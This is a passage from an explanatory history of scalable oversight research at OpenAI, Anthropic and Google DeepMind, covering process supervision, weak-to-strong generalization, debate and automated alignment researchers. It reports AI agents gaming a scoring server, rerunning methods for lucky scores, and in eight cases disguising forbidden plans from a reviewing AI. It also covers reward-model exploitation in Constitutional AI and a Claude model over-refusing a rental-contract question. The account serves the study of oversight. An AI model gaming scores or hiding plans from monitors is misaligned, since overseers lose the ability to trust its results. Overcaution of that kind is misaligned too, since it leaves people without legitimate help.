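OpenAI also tried giving judges smaller things to judge, as Ought had. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions came from a model based on GPT-4, and the labellers went through each one as far as its first mistake. A reward model learned to predict these labels. If it gives step i a probability p_i of being correct, the score for a solution with n steps is

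score = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

A ten-step solution whose steps each get 0.98 scores 0.82. If one of the steps gets 0.1 instead, the score falls to 0.08.

For comparison, the researchers trained another reward model only on whether the final answer was right. Each reward model then picked the best of many solutions to the same problem. The one trained on steps chose a correct solution to 78.2 per cent of the test problems, clearly more than the other. On recent mathematics and science exams, it scored 72.9 per cent and the other scored 63.8 per cent. Because the two reward models had learned from different data, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions, using the large step-based model as the labeller, and found that labelling steps still worked better.

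A model trained only on final answers can be rewarded for bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Labelling steps corrects this if people understand the steps. Lightman and colleagues did not go on to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether it would learn to write steps that merely look right. Human labels were also expensive, and later researchers found substitutes. Some researchers judge a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model on labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

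### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI made the third part of the plan the goal of a new team. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. Most of the previous alignment team joined, according to a post by Leike quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

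The team meant to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing to multiply its work. To make the first one trustworthy, it planned to do three things:

1. Produce a training signal for tasks that people cannot judge, with AI help for the judges and a better understanding of how models generalise from the tasks that people can judge.
2. Check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
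3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether these checks expose them.

OpenAI said a solution would have to include evidence strong enough to convince other machine learning and safety researchers. This standard is demanding because those researchers would have to evaluate the automated researcher's work.

Leike said in an interview that year that nobody knew how to align a vastly more intelligent system, and that people living today might never need to. In his view, they only needed to align the next generation of models, which could help align the one after. He had made the same inductive argument for recursive reward modeling in 2018, and this version also fails if small faults grow from one generation to the next.

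OpenAI promised its Superalignment work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to July 2023, spread over four years. Leike called this "not a small amount", AIwire reported. In December 2023 the company added a $10 million grants programme with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The programme offered $100,000 to $2 million to university laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers, and fellowships to graduate students.

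### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's best-known experiment, also from December 2023, was about what happens when the overseer's judgments are simply not good enough. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, could not test people supervising superhuman AI, because no such AI existed. They used a small model in place of the person and a large one in place of the AI:

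1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and train a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. This score is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

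If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student is right 78 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the PGR is 18/30, or 60 per cent. A student that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of zero.

A student can surpass its supervisor because the labels only have to indicate which task to do, not teach the student how to do it. Suppose the supervisor sorts film reviews into positive and negative but misses sarcasm. A student that already understands sarcasm might learn to judge whether a review is positive, or to predict whether its supervisor would call it positive. ARC's direct translator and human simulator differ in the same way.

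The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had taken about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended on the task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers raised the hardest case from about 25% to nearly 80% |
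| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than its supervisor |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the answers without the preferences added 10 to 20 percentage points |

The poor result in predicting people's preferences about ChatGPT answers matters most for oversight, because reward models make these predictions. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale badly to superhuman models.

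The method that worked so well on language questions changes what the student's training penalises:

loss = (1 − α) × disagreement with the supervisor + α × disagreement with the student's own best guess

Suppose the supervisor labels a sarcastic review positive, but the student predicts that it is negative. If α is zero, training pushes the student towards certainty that the review is positive. If α is 0.75, training pushes it towards 75 per cent confidence that the review is negative, so the student keeps its own answer. This is a good rule only when the student is much more likely than the supervisor to be right. When the two models were close in size, the rule sometimes made the student worse.

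When a student much larger than its supervisor was trained on weak labels, it often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language questions, but the researchers could identify that moment only because they had the correct answers.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warned that this might not hold for human supervisors. Their students had not been trained to predict the outputs of small language models, whereas future systems will have been trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may easily imitate human errors. The students' original training data also probably included similar language questions with good answers, while a superhuman system's most important knowledge may be of a kind that nobody has written down, and so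 harder to draw out. As a partial check, the researchers used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise a stronger vision model that had been trained without labels, and that student also surpassed its supervisor.

PGR is also an average, so it can hide where the remaining mistakes are. A student with a PGR of 80 per cent might make scattered errors, or it might fail whenever its supervisor has been systematically fooled. The second pattern would worry an overseer far more. The researchers also did not use any of the resulting reward models to train another system, which would then have had an incentive to find those errors. They described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice.

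### CriticGPT and readable solutions

Two more of the team's studies appeared in the summer of 2024, shortly after OpenAI dissolved the team. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) returned to critiques, this time of code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. In one example, the critic model, CriticGPT, pointed out a flaw in code that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked only that a file's path began with those characters, so a user could get around the restriction with a folder called "/safedir2".

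To train CriticGPT, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found something important or only sounded clever. Critic models trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

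CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The researchers thought the human reviewers did badly mainly because they wrote shorter reviews and sometimes did not know the relevant software.

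CriticGPT also flagged bugs that did not exist. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include a real bug, and also more likely to include an imaginary one. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions contained fewer imaginary bugs than critiques from CriticGPT alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

CriticGPT also found faults outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", and asked reviewers to re-check the answers it criticised. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewers agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. Some of that difference may arise because the reviewers re-checked only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

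McAleese and colleagues tested only short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread over many lines. Running the full training process with and without critics would have cost too much, so they assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better-trained models. They noted that this assumption could fail if the critics introduced consistent biases.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make a model's work easier to check, rather than give people a critic to help them check it. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers to primary-school mathematics problems, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, though usually correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

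The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a small one, the verifier, whose task was to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on the latest solutions. The verifiers became harder to fool, and people found the helpful solutions easier to check, even though no person had taken part in the training.

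The helpful prover's final solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and more often correct, but a model trained only for correctness still got more answers right. The researchers called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses how to reduce it. The method worked well with a verifier trained using a thousandth of the prover's compute, but failed with one ten times smaller than that and with one as large as the prover. It also needed problems with known answers, so it could not yet help with work that nobody can grade.

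### The end of the team

In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other members of OpenAI's board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving the company, and Leike resigned within hours. Three days later, Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time. He said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that week, ten months after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

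Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had received far less than the promised 20 per cent of computing power, through an ordinary budget that the company reviewed every quarter. One of them said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the final year. These accounts are anonymous, but they fit Leike's public complaint.

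Altman answered that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer reply, he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended OpenAI's safety record and wrote that nobody had a proven method for reaching human-level AI safely. OpenAI said that spreading the team's members across its research groups would help it meet its safety goals. Later that month, it set up a board committee on safety and security.

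Leike joined Anthropic in May to lead a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Sutskever co-founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, in June. Schulman took charge of OpenAI's alignment research but left for Anthropic in August, so two of the three people who wrote the 2022 plan were at Anthropic two years after publishing it. Other groups at OpenAI continued alignment research and later worked on monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

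## Anthropic's oversight research, 2021–2026

Anthropic already had an oversight programme when Leike and Schulman arrived from OpenAI in 2024. Its first large study, in 2022, was about how to test methods for overseeing systems more capable than people when no such system existed.

### Sandwiching

Cotra had proposed a way around this in 2021, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting experts or anything experts have written. Experts check the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. The model has memorised far more medical research than any doctor, but also plenty of discredited research and uninformed opinion.

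Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic turned this into a research plan with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are satisfied with it. In the outer loop, experts judge the result, and the researchers revise the oversight method and try again. The goal is a method that makes the inner loop succeed on the first attempt, because there would be no experts to run the outer loop for a superhuman system.

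The paper also restated the problem as one of getting trustworthy information out of an untrustworthy model. It defined a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as training on some good examples, would make it perform well. It defined a model as misaligned if it is capable in this sense but does badly when simply asked.

For a first experiment, the data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each of two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, MMLU, consists largely of practice exam questions, many of which need specialised knowledge. The other, QuALITY, has questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read a story. Both groups could freely question a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters.

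| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes weighted by confidence | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| The model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| The model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

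People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score on its own. Participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies. For questions about the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

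The assisted participants were much worse at knowing when they were right, which matters because overseers have no reason to check answers they are sure of. Their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the MMLU questions, but 19 per cent of those answers were wrong.

The experiment was also easier than real oversight in several ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their strategies worked. Answer keys took the place of experts. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group of five, because these two scored 84 and 89 per cent without help and so did not need the model. Unlike a debate, the experiment did not reward the assistant for defending a wrong answer.

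### Constitutional AI

In December 2022 Anthropic put AI feedback to practical use. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels saying which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles for choosing between answers and a similar set for criticising them, and called such a list a constitution. One principle favoured whatever "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The training worked as follows:

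1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticises its answer according to one of the principles, then rewrites it. It does this four times, with a principle picked at random each time.
3. A model that has had no training as an assistant learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
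4. The resulting model writes two answers to each provocative prompt, and another model chooses the less harmful one according to a principle.
5. A reward model trains on these choices, and reinforcement learning continues as in RLHF.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) replaced human judgments of harm with 182,831 AI judgments. The reward model trained on these and on 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and crowdworkers compared the finished models. The researchers chose the AI's principles in what they called an ad hoc way and thought a wider group should revise them.

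Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never gave an evasive answer. The comparison slightly favored the new assistant, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels used to train the other assistant had tended to reward evasion.

AI feedback caused new problems. When the judging model reasoned in writing before choosing, its confidence in every choice was almost 100 per cent, and an assistant trained on these labels gave extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by capping the judge's confidence at 60 per cent. With too much training, the assistant also learned to exploit its reward model, and became harsh or told most people who sent a provocative prompt that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

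The written critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and for large models, rewriting an answer without a critique worked about as well as rewriting it with one.

Constitutional AI mainly saved labour on judgments that most adults could have made themselves, such as recognising what is wrong with helping someone break into a neighbour's wifi. Bai and colleagues suggested that AI supervision might also work for more powerful systems if the supervisor kept pace in ability and remained aligned, but meeting those two conditions is most of the problem of scalable oversight.

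### Debate with Claude

By 2023 debate was the main part of Anthropic's oversight research. Bowman described the design in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides on work in progress. The debaters know more than the judge and are meant to use evidence the judge can check. Unlike in the original 2018 proposal, the judge can decline to decide if neither side makes a compelling case.

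The first tests with AI debaters used the QuALITY stories. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only the excerpts they chose to quote. Both debaters and the judge were versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 model, and each debater made one long argument without replying to the other. During training, the judge's accuracy on two-choice questions rose from 73 to 78 per cent. The debaters' Elo rating rose by 100 points, enough to beat their earlier versions about 64 per cent of the time. The judge became more accurate even as the dishonest debater became more persuasive, as the theory of debate requires. But the gain in accuracy was only five points, and no person judged these debates. Bowman thought AI judges were probably a good substitute for people during training.

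Reading a story is also within human ability. Bowman wanted to move to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that specialists in other sciences struggle to answer even after tens of minutes with Google. He expected that full demonstrations on it would need better language models, since GPT-4 with a search engine answered only 39 per cent of the questions correctly.

He ended with two difficulties that better models might not remove. The simplest argument for a true answer may be too complex for any judge, a problem close to the one Barnes and Christiano had met in their physics debates. Human judges may also have blind spots that training cannot remove.

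### Labels without people

Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, still hopes to build the automated alignment researcher he planned at OpenAI. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he conceded in January 2026 that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

One project from this period avoided the human judge altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to train a model on labels that it had produced itself. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that make sense together. If D is a set of examples x_i with labels y_i, its score is

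U(D) = α · Σ log P(y_i | x_i, the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where P is the probability the model gives to a label after seeing all the others, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose four solutions to maths problems are labelled "true" or "false". If the labels follow correctness, a concept the model already has, it might give each one a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, and the sum is 4 × log 0.9, or about −0.4. If the labels are random, it can only guess, and the sum is 4 × log 0.5, or about −2.8. Labelling everything "true" would also be easy to predict, so the second part penalises contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both being "true".

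Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower the score, so that the search does not get stuck.

On questions about common misconceptions and on checking maths solutions, models trained this way did as well as models trained on correct labels. They did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also tested the method on identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which language models far surpass people. Their method reached 80 per cent accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60 per cent. The researchers thought the first results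 were too good to be true, so they deleted the correct labels from their files and ran the experiments again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code.

They then used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant, on average, as high as one trained with high-quality human labels. The new assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

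The method can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory of why such methods work. According to the theory, both this method and debate search for the behaviour that is jointly most likely under the original model. But coherent labels can track what a well-informed person would believe rather than the truth, so the method could produce ARC's human simulator instead of its direct translator. The blog-post result shows that a model can be made to exceed its annotators' ability, though on a question whose answer was already recorded.

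### Automated researchers on weak-to-strong supervision

By 2026 Anthropic was testing whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weak model's labels, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had posed in 2023. Success on this problem is measured numerically, as the performance gap recovered (PGR), so nobody had to judge the quality of the research.

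Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 each began from a different broad research direction. They wrote code, trained models, posted findings to a shared forum and submitted predictions to a server that scored them by performance gap recovered (PGR). The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer.

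| | Time | Best PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers tuning four published methods | 7 days | 0.23 |
| Nine agents | 5 days (800 agent-hours) | 0.97 |

The agents' work cost about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and corrects its labels accordingly. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time on a kind of example and prefers response A, but the student gives response B an 80 per cent chance of being better, the weights are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for A and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for B. The corrected label therefore gives A a 27 per cent chance of being better.

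The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some agents took the five examples they were least sure of and, for each one, submitted the same predictions twice with only that answer changed, learning the correct answer from which version scored higher. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. On coding problems, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the programs. The researchers tried to patch the environment, but the agents found new ways to cheat.

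The comparison with people overstates the agents' advantage. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were effectively tuning on the test data. The two researchers were also adjusting existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Results on fresh tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding, while a second worked on maths but failed on coding. When the researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they had not drawn out the larger model's opinions well enough, but also acknowledged that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular data and models.

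Wen and colleagues concluded that automated research is already practical where results can be scored, and that the bottleneck would now be designing good scores. They found that the agents' ideas were still much quicker to check than to invent, but expected this to change if agents were trained only for results.

### Ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved on to ten problems that developers already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed training methods that took about half an hour on one processor, and were not allowed to train the small model to copy a stronger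 one.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so an agent can't succeed by improving on a single test. A method that closes 40 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another scores √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20 per cent, while one that closes 60 per cent on the first and nothing on the second scores zero.

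For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly all cases, to conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure. The top methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In some further runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

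As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts, so its result was partly due to luck. They also acknowledged that researchers at leading companies might have done better. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve their results.

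The version of the study on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, includes details that weaken the claim that the small models kept their general abilities. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, and five of them lowered scores by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost abilities was too coarse to reject drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

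The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, and none produced a winning method. In most of the 39, an agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed proposals. The agents and the system that confirmed the cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the true figure could be higher if they share blind spots.

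In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit that covered only the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The winning data consisted of only about 2,400 examples. Because the two models were close in ability, the test provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger one. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether any of their improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

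### Errors that reviewers miss

Both studies relied on a score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is about research that can't be scored. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

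Deploying a powerful AI system and waiting to see whether it misbehaves is unsafe, so researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply. Human judgment on such questions can be wrong in consistent ways, and training for human approval does not remove the errors that reviewers miss. AI agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

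The results must then be combined, which can go wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose a new model has an even chance of hiding its goals, and ten studies each find evidence that is twice as likely if the model is not hiding them. If the studies are independent, the chance that it is hiding its goals falls to 1 in 1,025. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one study, which would leave the chance at one in three. Agents that share training and parameters are likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

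Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, is more optimistic about part of the problem. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he compares much alignment research to biology, physics and computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results. Bowkis and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that physics corrects its mistakes through repeated testing, while a mistaken verdict in alignment could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

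Chen and colleagues largely accept the objection. They chose measurable failures partly because they could test fixes against a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible reviewer, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would allow agents to take on such research. However, the researchers could calculate the agents' PGR only because they had the correct answers.

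Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight on research tasks that specialists can judge but other people cannot, using the specialists' verdicts as the standard. This would apply Cotra's sandwiching experiment to alignment research.

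## Google DeepMind's oversight research, 2020–2026

DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023 to become Google DeepMind. By then Leike had taken his work on recursive reward modeling to OpenAI, and Irving had brought debate from OpenAI to DeepMind. DeepMind's first large oversight project after these moves was a chatbot called Sparrow. Its human judges answered simpler questions and read quoted evidence, but they had no model trained to assist them.

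Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, kept assistants as a long-term aim. They built a chatbot, Sparrow, partly to gain experience with dialogue, which they hoped to use later to supervise other AI systems. As an example, they described their own discussion of Sparrow's reply to a user who wanted a boyfriend. One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't, and a third then noticed a flaw that both had missed. The team thought capable AI systems could one day supply such corrections.

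### Sparrow

Sparrow was a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, that could search Google. InstructGPT's contractors had ranked whole answers. Glaese and colleagues also wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and had people judge them separately. Paid raters did two jobs:

1. They chose the best of several replies. If a reply drew on a search, they saw a short passage from the web page and said whether it supported the reply.
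2. They received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether it did.

One reward model learned to predict the preferences and another learned to predict whether a reply broke a given rule. Sparrow trained against both. When it answered a user, it also wrote eight possible replies, four of them based on search results, and gave the one with the highest score:

score = P × (r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n)^(1/n)

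Here P is the predicted chance that raters would prefer the reply to one of average quality, and r_i is the predicted chance that it follows rule i. Because the score uses the geometric mean of the r_i, a reply that raters strongly prefer can score well despite breaking a rule. Suppose an average reply has a 0.98 chance of following each of 23 rules, so it scores 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. Another reply has a 0.01 chance of following one rule and a 0.98 chance of following each of the others. Its geometric mean is 0.80, so it scores higher than the average reply if the predicted chance that raters would prefer it is above 61 per cent.

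Raters judged 78 per cent of Sparrow's replies with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence, compared with 61 per cent for an untrained version that always searched. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. Training helped with most rules, but not with those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that this was partly because Sparrow could often find a web page to support a bad answer. They had also collected less data on some of these rules, to protect the raters' well-being.

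Raters agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general. Their agreement was 0.53 on specific harms and 0.37 on whether a conversation was harmful, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a list of rules covers only the harms its writers anticipated. When people looked for harm of any kind, they found harms that no specific rule covered in at least 19 of 566 conversations.

A rater who sees one conversation at a time cannot notice faults that show only across many replies, such as a bias towards stereotypes. The researchers tested Sparrow for this bias with ambiguous questions about people from different social groups, to which the right answer was "I don't know". Reinforcement learning raised its average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias, apparently because Sparrow became less willing to say that it didn't know.

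Irving also told 80,000 Hours that Sparrow had become fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions, but readily wrote racist poems after the team trained it to write poetry as well. He gave this as a reason to doubt that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. When the interviewer suggested that a much more capable model would surely make the connection, Irving replied that a current Claude model had just refused to discuss his rental contract because it mistook the request for a cyberattack. He accepted that generalisation may improve as models do, but thought developers were relying on it too heavily. Both stories are anecdotes and don't show how often such failures happen.

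### Doubly-efficient debate

Under the 2018 theory of debate, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to win. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for rules under which the honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They called such a debate doubly efficient because the judge's work stays small too.

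Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had to allow for human judgment. The classic proofs that a weak judge can check a powerful computer apply to exactly defined calculations. Some of those results are false if the calculation can consult a black box, such as a person's opinion. The researchers avoided this problem by making two systems compete.

Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which require human judgment. In the simplest version of their protocol:

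1. Alice writes out every step.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

The debaters' work grows only slightly faster than T, while the number of human judgments stays the same however large T is. For example, if the task is to draft a legal contract, a person checks the same number of sentences whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand. The protocol uses cross-examination, which came out of Barnes's physics debates.

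People don't always agree, so in a second version Alice states probabilities. In one example, she reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because she expects 75 per cent of raters to find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

Small errors in Alice's probabilities could still add up. The theorem therefore limits how much the final result can depend on them:

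change in the probability of the result < K × largest change in the probability of any one judgment

The number of human judgments needed grows with K². Suppose a plan succeeds only if it passes 100 separate judgments. If it has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing each one, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If each chance falls by one percentage point, it succeeds only 33 per cent of the time. This 57-point drop means that K is at least 57 and K² is over 3,000, so having people check all 100 steps would require fewer judgments.

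Although the number of human judgments is fixed, it can be large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million samples of human judgment, even when K is 1. The theorem is useful for showing how the required resources grow, but nobody could run the protocol as written.

The main remaining assumption is that a person with enough time could check a written argument for the answer from start to finish, though the argument can't be exponentially long. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find, are still a problem where no such argument exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assumed that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and they left open what happens when the judges are consistently wrong about some questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols of this kind with one AI system instead of two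 competing ones.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

Most experiments with AI debaters, including Anthropic's, had used a single reading task in which the debaters had seen a story that the judge had not. A judge of superhuman AI would lack skill as well as information, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In three, the debaters had read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

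The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and four language models each served as judge in separate runs. The researchers compared debate with consultancy and direct answering. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the AI. In direct answering, the judge gets no help.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all types of task. This is a low bar, because a consultant who argues for a wrong answer faces no opponent. Compared with direct answering, the results were mixed:

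| Judge | Judge has not seen the article | Text tasks where judge and debaters have the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Debate better | Debate worse |

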